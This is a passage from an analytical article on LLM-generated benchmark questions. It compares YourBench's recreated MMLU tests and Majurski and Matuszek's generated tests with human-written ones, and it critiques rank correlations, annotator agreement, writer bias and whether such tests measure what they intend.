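4. Another program groups questions with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group. A question from a larger group counts for more in the score.

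The last rule gives the most weight to whatever the most models thought of asking, which may be an obvious fact.

Twenty trained annotators checked about 2,000 of the questions and judged roughly 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the passage. These criteria don't include whether the recorded answer is right, so the figure isn't comparable with SciResearcher's 94% for answers. The reported agreement of 0.71 isn't comparable with SciResearcher's 0.45 either, because Shashidhar and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which comes out higher than SciResearcher's measure, Fleiss' kappa, when reviewers approve most items. If individual annotators approved 80% to 85% of the questions, the same agreement would give a Fleiss' kappa between about 0.15 and 0.4.

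The annotators approved 96% of the questions from o3-mini, the highest share for any model. But those questions were also the least varied, apparently because they were limited to routine facts. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, and the annotators approved 81% of them. A developer who selects only for validity may get a test with little variety.

#### Reproducing MMLU

To find out whether such tests rank models correctly, Shashidhar and colleagues recreated the MMLU tests for seven academic subjects. They gave the tool a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Generating each set took under five minutes and cost less than $2. Eight models then took both the original and recreated tests.

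The averages below come from the published scores for each subject, because several of the published averages don't match their own rows.

| Model | Generated test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.9% | 83.4% |
| Qwen1 72B | 69.6% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.3% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| Qwen1 7B | 59.9% | 62.0% |
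| Llama 2 7B | 42.8% | 50.0% |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1.00. The formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between each model's two ranks. With the published averages, three models change places and the correlation is 0.93.

A correlation of 1.00 over these eight models is weaker evidence than it sounds. The second, third and fourth models are almost six points apart on MMLU but within 0.6 points of one another on the generated test, where each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Those gaps are too small to rank the three reliably, and even a random order would match the MMLU order one time in six. The next two models are also nearly tied.

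Mistakes of this kind barely lower the rank correlation. If the generated test had reversed the order of the three close models and swapped the next two, it would have been wrong about every close comparison, and the correlation would still have been 0.88. The high value comes mainly from the large gaps, such as the one between Llama 2 7B and everything else, but most people who compare models are choosing between close competitors.

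More questions make it easier to detect small differences between models. If two models differ by two percentage points and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the questions, a test needs about 1,400 questions to show the difference reliably. Generating that many is cheap, but extra questions reduce only random error. If a test gives the model that wrote it a six-point advantage, making the test ten times as long won't reduce that advantage.

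#### Same order, different subjects

The agreement was much weaker when the scores were split by subject. Over all 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was 0.30. Within a subject, the two tests mostly ranked the models in a similar order, but the difficulty of the subjects differed between the tests. Qwen2.5 72B scored 91% on MMLU's social science questions and 52% on the generated ones. In virology, it scored 56% on MMLU and 65% on the generated test. Its weakest subject was therefore virology on MMLU but social science on the generated test.

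Shashidhar and colleagues describe the generated questions as harder. In social science, difficulty may only partly explain the low scores. All but the weakest model scored between 46% and 52%, although the same models ranged from 80% to 92% on MMLU. Hard questions would usually separate strong models from weak ones more clearly. Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions would lower every model's score, as often happens after difficulty filtering. A review of the questions that every strong model got wrong would show which explanation is right.

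#### Comparing with human-written questions

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, compared model-written questions with human-written ones more broadly. They used 100 short texts from each of 12 existing collections of human-written questions. Thirteen models wrote new questions from the same texts, then answered both the new questions and the old ones.

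With multiple-choice questions from a mixture of five writers, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.91. Among the 13 models, a model's rank typically differed by one or two places from one test to the other. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.97.

The choice of writer made a large difference:

| Writer | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
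| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Mixture of five models | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The strongest models didn't always write the most useful tests. GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek found that longer questions tended to be easier, probably because the extra detail pointed to the answer. Telling a model to make questions self-contained can therefore create a new shortcut to the answer.

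Written answers agreed less well with the human-written questions for most writers. The format may therefore not improve a test by itself, although the study doesn't show whether the questions or the grading caused the lower agreement.

Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the existing human-written questions in the comparison and supplied their wrong options, and it also ranked as the best writer of multiple-choice questions. Majurski and Matuszek repeated the rewording with two other models and reported only small differences, so this overlap probably didn't decide the result.

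They also recreated six subjects from MMLU-Pro using textbooks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. When they checked 120 of these questions by hand, 111 had correct answers and 104 were fully supported by the text. One of the rejected answers stated that stainless steel has a protective layer of chromium oxide. This is chemically correct, but the textbook says only "an oxide layer", so a reviewer could accept or reject the answer depending on whether they checked it against chemistry or the text.

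#### The right order for the wrong reason

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that a test measures what its developers intend, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. The eight models in the YourBench experiment would probably rank in much the same order on a test of French vocabulary, even though that test wouldn't measure knowledge of anatomy.

Agreement between generated tests doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Majurski and Matuszek generated tests from two academic papers, one on artificial hands and one on benchmarks for language models. The two tests ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.97 for written answers. With written answers, two of Google's small Gemma 3 models beat every other model on both tests, including GPT-4.1, although they were only average in the multiple-choice version. They may be good at explaining such papers.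 But if the grading model was biased towards Gemma's writing style, both tests would contain the same error and still agree. There were no human-written questions on these papers to compare with.

A more direct check is to change one model's skill and see whether its score changes. On the expert-written LitQA2, a literature search tool more than quadrupled GPT-5.4's score. A generated test of finding and reading papers should show a similar gain when the same model gets the same tool. Argonne's radiation-biology questions might well rank models correctly, but they would fail this check because relevant passages barely raised Llama-3-8B's score.
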